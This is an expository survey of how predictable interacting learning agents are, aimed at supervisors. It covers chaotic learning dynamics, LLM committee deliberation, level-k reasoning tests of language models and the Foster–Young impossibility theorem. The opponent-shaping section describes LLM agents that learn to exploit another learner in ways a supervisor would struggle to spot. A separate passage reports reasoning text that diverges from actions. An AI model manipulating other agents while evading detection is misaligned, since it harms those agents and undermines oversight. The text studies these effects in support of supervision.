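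Learning is much less likely to settle when agents have many actions to choose from. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) gave two simulated players 50 possible moves each and drew the payoffs at random. They varied how quickly the players forgot past rounds and the correlation between their payoffs, from −1 (one player's gain is the other's loss) to 0 (unrelated). Learning tended to settle when the players forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum. With long memories and payoffs closer to unrelated, it mostly ended in cycles or chaos.

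In the most irregular runs, a move could have a probability as low as 10^−72 for long periods and then become highly likely. An action missing from ten thousand rounds of logs may therefore come back. Total payoffs alternated between calm stretches and bursts of large swings, much as prices do in a financial market. A supervisor who looked during a calm stretch could easily conclude that the group had settled.

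The usual way to forecast an irregular system from data is to find past moments that resemble the present one and see what followed. This works if the motion has only a few independent dimensions. Galla and Farmer found motion with so many dimensions that no realistic log would contain a close enough match. They conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any algorithm (Foster and Young's theorem, in the next section, concerns a related limit on rational players). They also suggest that people may learn in or near the chaotic region, though most of the experiments behind this suggestion used games with few moves.

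Sanders and colleagues extended the work to more players. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, they derived the condition for learning to settle on a single fixed point:

**α/β > √(e × (p − 1))**

Here p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. Two players need a ratio above 1.65, ten need 4.9 and 101 need 16.5. These values depend on the units of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, but their growth with p does not. When the players' interests conflict, the boundary also moves towards higher ratios, and the stable region shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity. When their interests partly coincide, the group usually still settles, but adding players makes it more likely that it could settle in any of several places.

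A large group can meet the condition if its members forget faster, but it is then stable mainly because they hardly react to differences in what their actions earn. At a ratio of 16.5, an agent choosing between two actions picks the one that earns 1 more per round only 51.5% of the time.

The evidence for large groups is mostly mathematical. A game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion payoff numbers, so Sanders and colleagues tested their boundary only in simulations of two to five players, with just four actions each in the five-player games. In those games, learning settled somewhat more often than the formula implies. They published no Lyapunov exponents (the growth rates that define chaos), although they say they computed many and that most of the unsettled groups were chaotic.

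### When learning does settle

Game theorists have proved convergence for several broad classes of game. In a *dominance-solvable* game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, players can rule out bad actions one by one until each has a single choice left. In a *coordination* game, players gain by matching each other's actions. In a *potential* game, when one player changes action to raise their own payoff, a single quantity shared by all players also rises. In a *supermodular* game, a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. Pangallo and colleagues found that in two-player, two-action games of these kinds, best replies never form a loop and learning converges.

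For a supervisor, the average behaviour of randomly drawn games is weak evidence about real markets or teams with a common reward, because such systems are hardly typical draws. Galla and Farmer argue that any real game is a possible draw, so one can estimate its players' memory and the correlation between their payoffs, then look up the likely outcome. But in a random game, the payoffs from charging $14.99 and $15.00 are unrelated, whereas in a real market they are nearly the same. Engineers also often give a whole team one common reward, which makes their interaction a potential game by construction.

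Looking for loops is probably more informative. This means starting from some combination of actions, letting one agent at a time switch to its best reply, and seeing whether the group stops or returns to a combination it has already visited. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which such loops predicted the failure of six different learning algorithms, although the games in that work were random too.

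A well-designed game is still no guarantee. Bielawski and colleagues studied drivers who choose between two roads, each of which costs more the busier it is. This is a potential game, about as well-behaved as games get. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road, and suppose that at equilibrium it is 40%. Written in terms of the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), their learning rule is

next log-odds = (1 − σ) × log-odds − a × (x − 0.4)

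where σ is the memory loss and a is the strength of the drivers' response. Without forgetting, each day multiplies a small deviation from 40% by 1 − 0.24a, so the drivers settle only if a is below about 8.3. And a is proportional to the amount of traffic. If a = 5, they settle. Double the traffic and a is 10, so the same drivers, learning in the same way, never do.

Bielawski and colleagues show what happens at a = 35, which anyone can check with a calculator. With no forgetting, the first road's share over the first nine days is 20%, 99.6%, almost zero, 22%, 99.3%, almost zero, 15%, 99.9%, almost zero. These values roughly repeat every three days, but the next three, 54%, 1% and 99.99%, break the pattern.

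A memory loss of 0.5 prevents this chaos. The share then alternates between about 99% and almost zero, and with this pair of roads no value of a produces anything more complicated. At a memory loss of 0.25, chaos still occurs but needs a much stronger response. Forgetting can therefore make a group predictable, but the outcome here is still poor because nearly all the drivers crowd onto one road each day.

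### How far ahead a forecast reaches

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting point grows on average by a factor of e^λ per step. The growth rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. Solving for the time at which the error becomes intolerable gives the prediction horizon:

**time = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)**

If errors double every five rounds, λ is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139, and an initial error of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 33 rounds. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state adds only about 17 rounds to the forecast horizon, while halving λ doubles it to about 66. A supervisor can therefore often extend the forecast more by slowing the agents' reactions than by buying better sensors.

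The drivers without forgetting are far less predictable. Changing the share who start on the first road from 20% to 20.01% produces two different forecasts for day 15, 22% and 29%. The error has grown almost 700-fold, doubling about every 1.6 days. By day 21 the forecasts are 47% and 84%, too far apart for either to be useful.

The formula holds only while the error is small, because two forecasts of a percentage can't differ by more than 100 points. It also applies only to behaviour that stays within bounds. The runaway textbook prices on Amazon weren't chaotic. They grew exponentially, and so did any forecast error in dollars, but a forecast that began 1% too high would have stayed 1% too high.

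### What remains predictable

Forecasts of averages can hold even when daily forecasts fail. The drivers' rule without forgetting is a version of *multiplicative weights*, the best-known method of no-regret learning. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the single best action throughout. A method is *no-regret* if the regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other agents do. Multiplicative weights has this property if the agent's adjustments shrink over time at a suitable rate.

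With adjustments of constant size, as here, the long-run average traffic still stays close to 40%. The log-odds fall by a × (x − 0.4) each day but stay within bounds, so the daily deviations from 40% must nearly cancel over a long period. In the two runs that end at 47% and 84% on day 21, the averages over the preceding 21 days are 39.8% and 39.6%. A supervisor could use the average to plan road maintenance even without being able to predict tomorrow's traffic.

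The average cost, however, can be well above its equilibrium value. If the cost of the first road is 0.6x and that of the second is 0.4(1 − x), each driver's cost at equilibrium is 0.24. In the run that starts at 20%, the average cost is 0.42, because most drivers are usually on whichever road is jammed. A driver who never switched would have had an average cost of about 0.24, so these learners do have regret. The average share also moves away from equilibrium once the drivers forget. With a memory loss of 0.5, it is close to 50% instead of 40%, so the forgetting that made single days predictable also makes the equilibrium a worse forecast of the long-run average.

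A textbook result guarantees that the average play of true no-regret learners approaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, it approaches a wider set of outcomes, which may be too wide to help with forecasting.

A supervisor who needs to know about the next few rounds can sometimes calculate the range of possible outcomes. Smith and Johnson call this range a corridor in *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents*, and introduce the idea with two dice. Die A gives −5, +3 or +8 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Die B gives −10, −8 or +3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The player rolls die A after a positive result and die B after a negative one.

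If we start with A, the total after two rolls can take only seven values. It has an 82% chance of being between −2 and +16 and no chance of being between −12 and −3. The forecast also depends on the present state. The first roll of A adds 1.6 on average, but in the long run the total falls by about 0.7 per roll, so the range of likely totals rises at first and later falls.

Smith and Johnson then did the same for 101 agents that repeatedly choose between two options, where the less popular option wins. Each agent has two fixed strategies that respond to the last two outcomes. It uses whichever strategy did better over the last two rounds, and sits out if neither did well enough. The last four outcomes therefore determine everything except some coin tosses that break ties, so there are only 16 possible states. They could calculate the exact probability of every total 15 and 25 rounds ahead.

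Ties arise only in certain states, so the corridor doesn't widen with the square root of time, as it would if the group drifted at random. Smith and Johnson's *Evolution Management in a Complex Adaptive System* notes that the randomness at each step depends on the past. In some periods few agents toss coins to break ties, and the forecast is unusually sharp. The supervisor needs to know how many agents hold each pair of strategies, but not which ones.

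This helps supervisors of simple agents, but it's less clear how much it helps supervisors of more complex ones. If each agent looked back three outcomes and scored its strategies over ten rounds, there would be 8,192 states. More seriously, these agents only choose between two strategies they had from the start. If an agent writes itself a new strategy, the table behind the forecast changes and the supervisor has to start again.

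### Language models that deliberate

Language-model agents don't obviously follow any of these learning rules, so in 2026 several groups of researchers looked for instability in the agents directly. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and under *greedy decoding* it always takes the token with the highest score. Much of the instability begins when two tokens score almost the same, because a tiny disturbance can then change which one the model takes, and it continues from a different text.

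Rounding is one such disturbance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the order in which a chip adds them can affect the last digits. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the numerical inputs of two models. Most changes had no effect, but a few caused sudden jumps. They then constructed a near-tie between tokens and tested a grid of inputs around it, differing by no more than 10^−8 in each direction. About 16% of neighbouring points had different winning tokens.

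This result shows extreme sensitivity at certain points, though Islam and colleagues call it chaos. They measured a single pass through the model, so errors could not grow from round to round. They suggest that this sensitivity explains many failures of multi-agent systems, but they didn't test that.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) comes closer to a test for chaos by following a small model through long answers. After a slight disturbance, the model usually went on producing exactly the same words, while the difference in its internal state stayed hidden and sometimes shrank. Then one token changed, and the answer abruptly separated from the undisturbed one. The paper interprets this as showing hallmarks of chaos, but also reports that an exponential curve generally fits the separation badly. Without steady exponential growth, there is no reliable λ for the horizon formula.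 The paper recommends recording how many tokens pass before the two answers first differ, which seems a better measure for a supervisor too.

When one agent in a committee produces a different token, the others may ignore the change or build on it. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model discuss health financing for 20 rounds. Exact reruns gave identical transcripts. They also disturbed the model's internal state at selected tokens. This changed the text within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the leading candidates for the next token were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one candidate was well ahead.

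The researchers let the committee continue from 15 of the changed texts. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four led to a different preference or decision, and in three of those the final decision changed. The researchers chose these cases because they had already branched, so three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often a real committee's decision would change. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say they are not claiming chaos.

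Their earlier study used disturbances that a supervisor is more likely to encounter. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, gave a committee of the same kind 20 versions of each of 12 policy problems that differed only in wording or layout. The committees often reached different decisions on different versions of the same problem. When the agents judged independently instead of deliberating, their decisions usually depended less on the wording, so discussion seems to have amplified differences that were partly there already.

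Shimao and colleagues also repeatedly ran committees of commercial models with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. Opinions in different runs still drifted apart, at estimated rates of 0.022 per round for identical agents, 0.054 for copies of one model with assigned roles and 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. The rate for committees with both mixed models and assigned roles was 0.052, so more variety doesn't always make a committee less stable.

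In the horizon formula, these rates correspond to doubling times of about 31, 13 and 7 rounds. But Shimao and colleagues fitted them to rounds 3 to 20, over which the fitted curves grow only 1.5-fold, 2.5-fold and fivefold. That is too little growth to tell an exponential from a straight line. They treat the rates as an index of instability, not as proof of chaos. The fits also imply that at least a fifth of the final disagreement was present by round 3, and about two thirds in the slowest case. The first few rounds may therefore matter more than the growth rate to someone supervising a 20-round committee.

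Shortening the committee's memory also helped. When each agent saw the last three arguments instead of the last 15, the rate fell in all four problems tested. This resembles the result for the drivers, but forgetting old payoffs is different from not rereading old arguments, so the two results may have different causes.

Other experiments have found deliberation that converges. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from symptoms, state probabilities, read one neighbour's answer and revise over five rounds. If the agents were only averaging their opinions, no probability could rise above the highest starting value. In one run, the probability of the right diagnosis began at about 0.60 and reached 0.93. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden *anchor*, an opinion towards which the agent drifts whatever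 its neighbour thinks:

new opinion = opinion + g × (neighbour's opinion − opinion) + h × (anchor − opinion)

They estimated the anchors from the recorded opinions. Across 90 runs with three models, h averaged about 0.35, and the final opinions lay within the range of the anchors in 60% to 74% of runs, depending on the model. If the equation is right, a shift in all the agents' starting opinions by the same amount would shrink by about 35% every round, leaving about 12% after five rounds, whereas in a chaotic system small shifts grow.

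The equation's accuracy depends on the language model. Pokharel and Dantu fitted it to two runs of each case and predicted the third. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 44% of the variation in the agents' step-by-step changes, against about 5% for simple averaging. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss-20b it did far worse. So the support comes from one model on one task, and Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from behaviour rather than finding them inside the model.

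The Llama agents' first-round opinions, though, were a poor guide to what followed. In 77% of their runs, an agent at some point gave the right diagnosis a probability more than 0.10 above every starting value. Convergence also doesn't mean that the group is correct. The Llama agents ended up favouring the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

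## Working out how deeply the agents reason about one another

The learners in the previous section adjust to payoffs they have already received. An agent can also predict what the others will do, while they try to predict what it will do. To forecast such an agent's behavior, a supervisor has to estimate its reasoning depth, which is the number of steps of this reasoning it carries out, because an error of one step can reverse the forecast.

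### Counting steps in a guessing game

Suppose everyone in a room names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who doesn't think about the others might say 50, the middle of the range. A player who expects everyone to say 50 will say 33, one who expects 33 will say 22, and one who expects 22 will say 15. Each further step of reasoning brings the number closer to zero, and the game's only equilibrium is for everyone to name zero.

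Game theorists assign players levels according to how deeply they reason about one another. A level-0 player acts without any model of the others, and a level-k player gives the best reply to players at level k − 1.

Most people stop reasoning about the other players after a few steps. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the average guess in Nagel's 1995 experiment was 36.7. A player does best by reasoning just one step further than the others. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a player near level 2 would win, and one who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would lose.

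A more realistic version lets each player expect a mixture of lower levels. Camerer and colleagues assumed that levels in a population follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, and that players know the true proportions of the levels below their own. Albrecht and Stone report that this model gives an average level of 1.5 when fitted to a large collection of human play. With that average, there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player then expects an average guess of 40 and chooses 27 instead of 22. To predict a player's guess, a supervisor therefore needs to know both the player's level and the mix of levels that player expects to face.

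### Two robots that think alike

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995) formalised the Recursive Modeling Method, which turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure for artificial agents. The agent lists its own payoff for every combination of actions, then the payoffs it thinks the other agent has, then the payoffs it thinks the other agent attributes to it, and so on until its information runs out. At the deepest level, it treats every action as equally likely. It then works back up, finding the best reply at each level.

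For example, two repair robots must each choose between an eastern site with four jobs and a western site with three. If they choose the same site, they split its jobs equally. A robot with no idea where the other will go expects (4 + 2)/2 = 3 jobs in the east and (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25 in the west, so it goes east. If it expects the other to reason this way, it goes west, where it expects three jobs instead of the two it would get in the east. If it expects the other to go west for that reason, it goes east.

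Robots at every odd level go east, and robots at every even level from 2 upwards go west. Two copies of the same robot, reasoning flawlessly to the same depth, therefore collide every time, while robots one level apart never do. The supervisor can't tell a level-1 robot from a level-3 robot using logs of this game, however long they run, and this matters once the robots move to a game in which the two levels behave differently.

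### Beliefs about beliefs

The robots knew how many jobs there were, but agents more often have private evidence. Predicting another agent then means estimating what it has seen. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) handles this with *interactive POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation.

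Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door scores 10, opening the tiger door scores −100, and listening scores −1. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. On a single turn, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure of the tiger's side. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure, so it listens again, and a second growl from the left makes it 97% sure.

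In the two-agent version, a second agent faces the same doors. Whenever either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random side, and the growls heard so far no longer indicate where it is. The first agent therefore benefits from predicting whether the second is about to open a door, which depends on what the second has heard.

Suppose both agents start with no idea where the tiger is, each listens once, and the first hears a growl from the left. The first agent now believes the tiger is on the left with probability 85%. It can also work out that the second agent heard a growl from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%. So it gives a 74.5% chance that the second agent thinks the left is more likely, and a 25.5% chance that it thinks the right is. Together, these beliefs about the tiger and the other agent form a *nested belief*. It's at level 1 because it treats the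 other agent as having beliefs about the tiger only. A level-2 belief would also cover what the second agent thinks the first one heard.

An agent with a level-0 belief generally considers only the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. At a higher level l, its belief also covers models of the other agents at levels up to l − 1.

An agent's nested beliefs about other agents have to stop at some level, because an agent that reasoned without limit would need a complete model of an agent that had a complete model of it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also involve self-reference. A program can only approximate infinitely nested beliefs, so they cut the nesting at a chosen level. This guarantees that the calculation ends, but an opponent that reasons more deeply than the cut allows can surprise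 the agent.

Planning takes a lot of computation even when the nesting is cut off at a finite level. If an agent considers M possible models of the other at each level, planning at level l requires solving about M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) reduces the work by representing each belief with a few hundred random samples. In the tiger game, one update with 500 samples took 0.148 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at level 2. A current computer would do both much faster, but the level 2 update would presumably still take hundreds of times as long, because each of its samples contains a model with samples of its own.

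Most of this computation is needed because agents have private evidence. In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) studied games in which every agent sees everything. One policy per agent per level is then enough, so computation grows only in proportion to the depth. For agents with imperfect sensors, they suggest treating the other agent as if it sees everything, and they prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the error in predicting its actions. A supervisor with complete logs of what each agent observed can similarly remove its own uncertainty about those observations, but not the agents' uncertainty about one another.

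Designers also have reasons not to build agents that reason through many levels. Albrecht and Stone cite de Weerd and colleagues' tests in repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, where reasoning beyond level 2 brought no significant benefit. *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* reports that deeper models usually help in a simulated market, but sometimes barely noticeably, and that an agent sometimes does better to ignore an imperfect deeper model. Level 1 or 2 is therefore a sensible first guess for agents programmed to reason recursively. A language model's depth is harder to guess because nobody set it.

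### What an error of one level costs

In the guessing game, misjudging a deep player's level is harmless, because players at levels 5 and 6 make similar guesses, 6.6 and 4.4. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed a game in which the same mistake does harm. In Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player earns the number they pick, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's number, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's.

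A player who ignores the others picks 20. If both neighbours pick 20, the best choice is 17, which earns 17 + 10 = 27. The best reply to 17 is 14, and the best reply to 14 is 11. But when the neighbours pick 11, undercutting them means picking 8 and earning 18, whereas picking 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. So the choices at successive levels are

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

and then 20 again.

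A supervisor who mistakes a level-4 player for a level-3 player will forecast 11, but the player will pick 18. Averaging the two forecasts doesn't help, because neither player would pick 14 or 15. It's better to assign each number a probability and prepare for both.

The players also earn less when they make the same mistake. A player who expects level-3 neighbours picks 18, hoping to earn 21. If the neighbours are at level 4, they also pick 18, and the player earns 18 instead of the 25 that picking 15 would have earned.

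The game does make depth easy to measure. Suppose an agent picks its intended number four times in five and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random. A level-4 player is then 76 times as likely as a level-3 player to pick 18, so a single observation is nearly enough to tell them apart. Zhang and Sarkar call a game *level-K distinguishable* if every depth up to K leads to a different action. Many popular tests fail this condition. In a simple version of one negotiation game that researchers have used to test language models, a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player.

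### How deeply people and language models reason

The usual laboratory games are suited to people, so they distinguish at most about four levels of reasoning. Within that range, models tend to reason more deeply than people. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Kader and Lee in which language models tuned for reasoning took about three steps, while people took fewer than two. Teo reports that in a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues, leading models guessed around 18 in the two-thirds game. This was deeper reasoning than the game calls for against people, where 24.5 would have been the better guess.

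To test deeper reasoning, Zhang and Sarkar gave four models four games, each playable to depth 10. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, so a model facing a level-6 opponent had to give the level-7 action. In the other, the model had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. The table gives the range across the four models, using the least noisy of three sets of past moves.

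| Game | Correct when told the opponent's depth | Correct when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified two-player 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction (losers pay their bids too) | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game (two players claim shares of a fixed total) | 49–88% | under 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every range in the first column. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step early, although each step it took was correct. Its answers were within one level of the target in at least 91% of trials in every game, but an error of one level can still matter, as the gap between 11 and 18 shows.

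The losses in the second column are uneven. In the all-pay auction most answers were only one level off, whereas in the Nash demand game hardly any were close. Sonnet did better in the first two games when it had to infer the depth. The models also made odd mistakes at the extremes. They recognised an opponent that wasn't reasoning at all, but then reasoned several steps too far. They identified the deepest opponent almost exactly, yet played the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials.

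When the opponent's depth was known, the depth of the models' written reasoning nearly always matched that of their actions, so a supervisor could have predicted their actions from the text. With noisier records of past play, the two no longer matched at any depth. A supervisor who relies on an agent's written reasoning should therefore check that its depth matches that of the agent's actions in conditions like those the agent will face.

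Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report less favorable evidence in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*. They had 50 agents running on GPT-5 decide each round whether to join a public project. An agent that joins earns its own private value for the project (between 0 and 49), plus β for each participant, minus a cost announced that round. When the cost rises, some agents should leave, which makes staying less attractive to the rest. At equilibrium, a cost increase of 1 should reduce participation by about 1.3 agents if β is 0.25, and by about 4 if β is 0.75.

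The agents came closer to equilibrium when costs rose steadily than when they swung up and down. The equilibrium depends only on the current cost, so the order of the costs shouldn't affect agents that work it out by reasoning. When the agents could see three earlier rounds and β was 0.25, participation was typically within 0.8 agents of equilibrium under steadily rising costs, but off by 7.3 when the costs jumped up and down in narrowing swings. With β at 0.75, the errors were 5.6 and 14.2, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly extending trends instead of reasoning about one another.

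The order effect does suggest that, but two other results complicate the interpretation. Seeing earlier rounds also helped considerably when costs jumped in widening swings, where there was no steady trend to extend. And agents that saw no history, for whom the order can't have mattered, missed by about 6 in the rising sequence and 17 in the widening one with β at 0.25, so something besides order must have differed between the runs.

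The larger errors at high β also have a simpler explanation. In this game, each extra step of reasoning multiplies the remaining distance from equilibrium by β. After two steps, an agent has 1/16 of the original distance left if β is 0.25, but 9/16 if β is 0.75. Even a perfectly competent level-2 player would therefore do worse when the agents depend more on each other.

Teo argues that a language model reasons at the same level throughout a game. The study used the older Qwen 2.5 family, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds game, each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers instead of spreading out as people's do. The largest model guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. If each step of reasoning takes two-thirds of the previous number, 44.4 is two steps from 100 but less than one step from 50, so a supervisor also has to know which number an agent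 starts from.

The evidence that the level stays fixed comes from a second, ten-round game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token a player puts in a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give 0.91 fewer each round on average. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly, and even announcing the last round barely changed the largest model's contributions.

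This shows the models didn't adjust much, but it is only indirect evidence that their depth of reasoning was fixed. A contributed token always costs its owner 0.6, so a selfish player who reasons even one step gives nothing in a single round. Steady giving looks more like a fixed willingness to cooperate. Teo also notes that stronger models in another benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round.

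### Whether the findings conflict

Zhang and Sarkar's models reasoned accurately to depth 10, while Liu and colleagues' agents hardly seemed to reason about each other at all. The results are mostly compatible, because the first shows what models can do when told how deeply to reason, and the second shows what they do without that instruction. In Zhang and Sarkar's own experiment, leaving out the instruction cut one model's accuracy in the Nash demand game from 88% to under 3%.

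Depth therefore depends on the opponents a model expects, and isn't fixed like its number of parameters. A capable agent should play at level 2 if it expects level-1 opponents, and at level 7 if it expects level-6 opponents. A supervisor who writes the prompts can make the agents easier to forecast by telling them plainly what the other agents are like. This description has to be true, or the agents will reason accurately from a false premise.

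If Liu and colleagues are right about trends, a forecasting method that worked well while prices or workloads moved steadily deserves little trust once they begin to jump. A supervisor could easily test for this by replaying the same conditions to the agents in a different order.

Teo's result is unlikely to hold for every model. The language model in the experiment by Singh and colleagues was clearly revising something, since it recovered after its opponent switched strategy. Where Teo's result does hold, a supervisor could measure an agent's level once and use it for the whole game. But it seems safer to measure the level again whenever the model, the prompt or the other agents change.

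### Steering how another agent learns

An agent that can predict how another agent learns may be able to influence what the other learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. In the first well-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect the opponent's next update. Two LOLA agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, copying the other's last move. But a LOLA agent must know its opponent's learning rule, and it looks only one update ahead. In later methods, the agent treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error which behaviour works best over that game.

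Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the later approach to language models. They trained pairs of agents, based on a Google model with two billion parameters, on repeated two-action games. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every block of 20 rounds. The *shaper* saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five blocks, to maximise its total reward over all of them. It could therefore benefit from giving up reward in the first block if that changed the learner's behaviour in its favour in the fourth.

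Two ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma ended up always betraying each other, and each earned 1 per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady for a while so that the learner kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. In matching pennies, two ordinary learners broke even, but a shaper won almost every round against an ordinary learner. Giving an ordinary learner a richer history wasn't enough to produce these results.

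Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can play safe by catching a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and earned 1.30 each on average. With a shaper, both hunted stags and earned 3.96.

The experiment used small models that chose between two single-word moves without talking to each other. The learner retrained its parameters between blocks, so the experiment didn't test agents that learn through notes and memories. It still exposes a weakness in the methods above. A supervisor who studied the exploited learner would find its learning rule unchanged, and no single move would give the supervisor reason to suspect the other agent.

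Exploitation is easier to detect from payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always betraying, and in matching pennies it can break even on average by tossing its coin. An agent that keeps earning less than it could guarantee by itself is being exploited or is learning badly, and either is worth investigating. This check can miss exploitation, however. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, the shaped learner earned 1.01, about what a driver can guarantee by always swerving, even against one who never does.

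### What rational players cannot learn about each other

Prediction can fail even without limits on depth of reasoning, computing power or evidence. Foster and Young prove this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* for players who are perfectly rational and can observe each other forever.

Their example is a version of matching pennies. Player A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. The prize is an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Each player knows how much it likes each prize but doesn't know the other's tastes.

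Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds and is due to play tails. A predicts tails and plays tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same happens to any prediction that leads a player to a definite choice. For both to predict well, at least one of them must intend to choose at random.

A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B will randomize only if its payoffs from the four outcomes make it indifferent at exactly that probability. After ten rounds, B could have reached only finitely many predictions, because there are only finitely many histories, while its payoffs could be any numbers in a range. The probability of exact indifference is therefore zero, so in practically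 every round at least one player predicts badly.

This argument covers players who care only about the next round. Patient players could in principle arrange more elaborate patterns of play, so the full proof is longer. If both players predicted well over a long stretch, neither could expect to win much, since one's gain is nearly the other's loss and each can roughly break even by tossing a fair coin. But a player who made a predictable choice would let the other profit, so both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Each would then have to be exactly indifferent between, for example, playing heads in all of those rounds and playing tails in all of them, which again happens with probability zero.

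The theorem applies under these conditions:

- There are two players, in a game close to zero-sum whose equilibria all require every action to have some probability.
- Nature adds a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, however much or little they care about the future.
- They learn only from each other's observed actions, by any method at all.

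Under these conditions, for almost all payoffs, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict, and play never comes close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed. Foster and Young extend a weaker result to every finite game whose payoffs receive normally distributed noise. In those games, the probability of failure is positive but could be tiny.

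Kalai and Lehrer had earlier proved a seemingly opposite result. Their players start with probabilities for the strategies their opponents might be using and update them by Bayes' rule. If those starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponents' actual strategies a nonzero probability, the players learn to predict their opponents' play with certainty.

Nachbar objects that this condition is very hard to meet in games like matching pennies. Suppose each player assumes that the other tosses a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. Each estimates the bias and plays the best reply, which is almost always a definite heads or tails and changes from time to time. So neither player tosses a coin of fixed bias, and each uses a strategy the other never considered. Letting the players consider more strategies doesn't easily help, because it also changes their best replies.

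The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that players are perfectly rational. Such a player is hard to predict because it switches completely from heads to tails if tails is worth even a billionth more, but real agents rarely do this. The learners in the previous section chose slightly worse actions almost as often as better ones, so they could randomise without being exactly indifferent. The proof doesn't apply to them, or to language-model agents that pick their words partly at random. Both may still be unpredictable for other reasons, such as chaos.

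### A supervisor who can see both hands

The theorem concerns the players, not their supervisor. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour, much as the drivers' average traffic stayed near equilibrium even though their daily traffic was chaotic.

A supervisor who knows the payoffs and the code can often predict the agents' moves much better than by using averages. In the ten rounds of the prize example, A played heads six times. If B best-responds to past frequencies and values the prizes about equally, B will play tails next, and anyone who knows that rule can predict this. The perfectly rational players are also easy for an outsider to predict, at least if they care only about the next round, because they hardly ever randomise. But they fail to predict each other because neither knows the other's payoffs.

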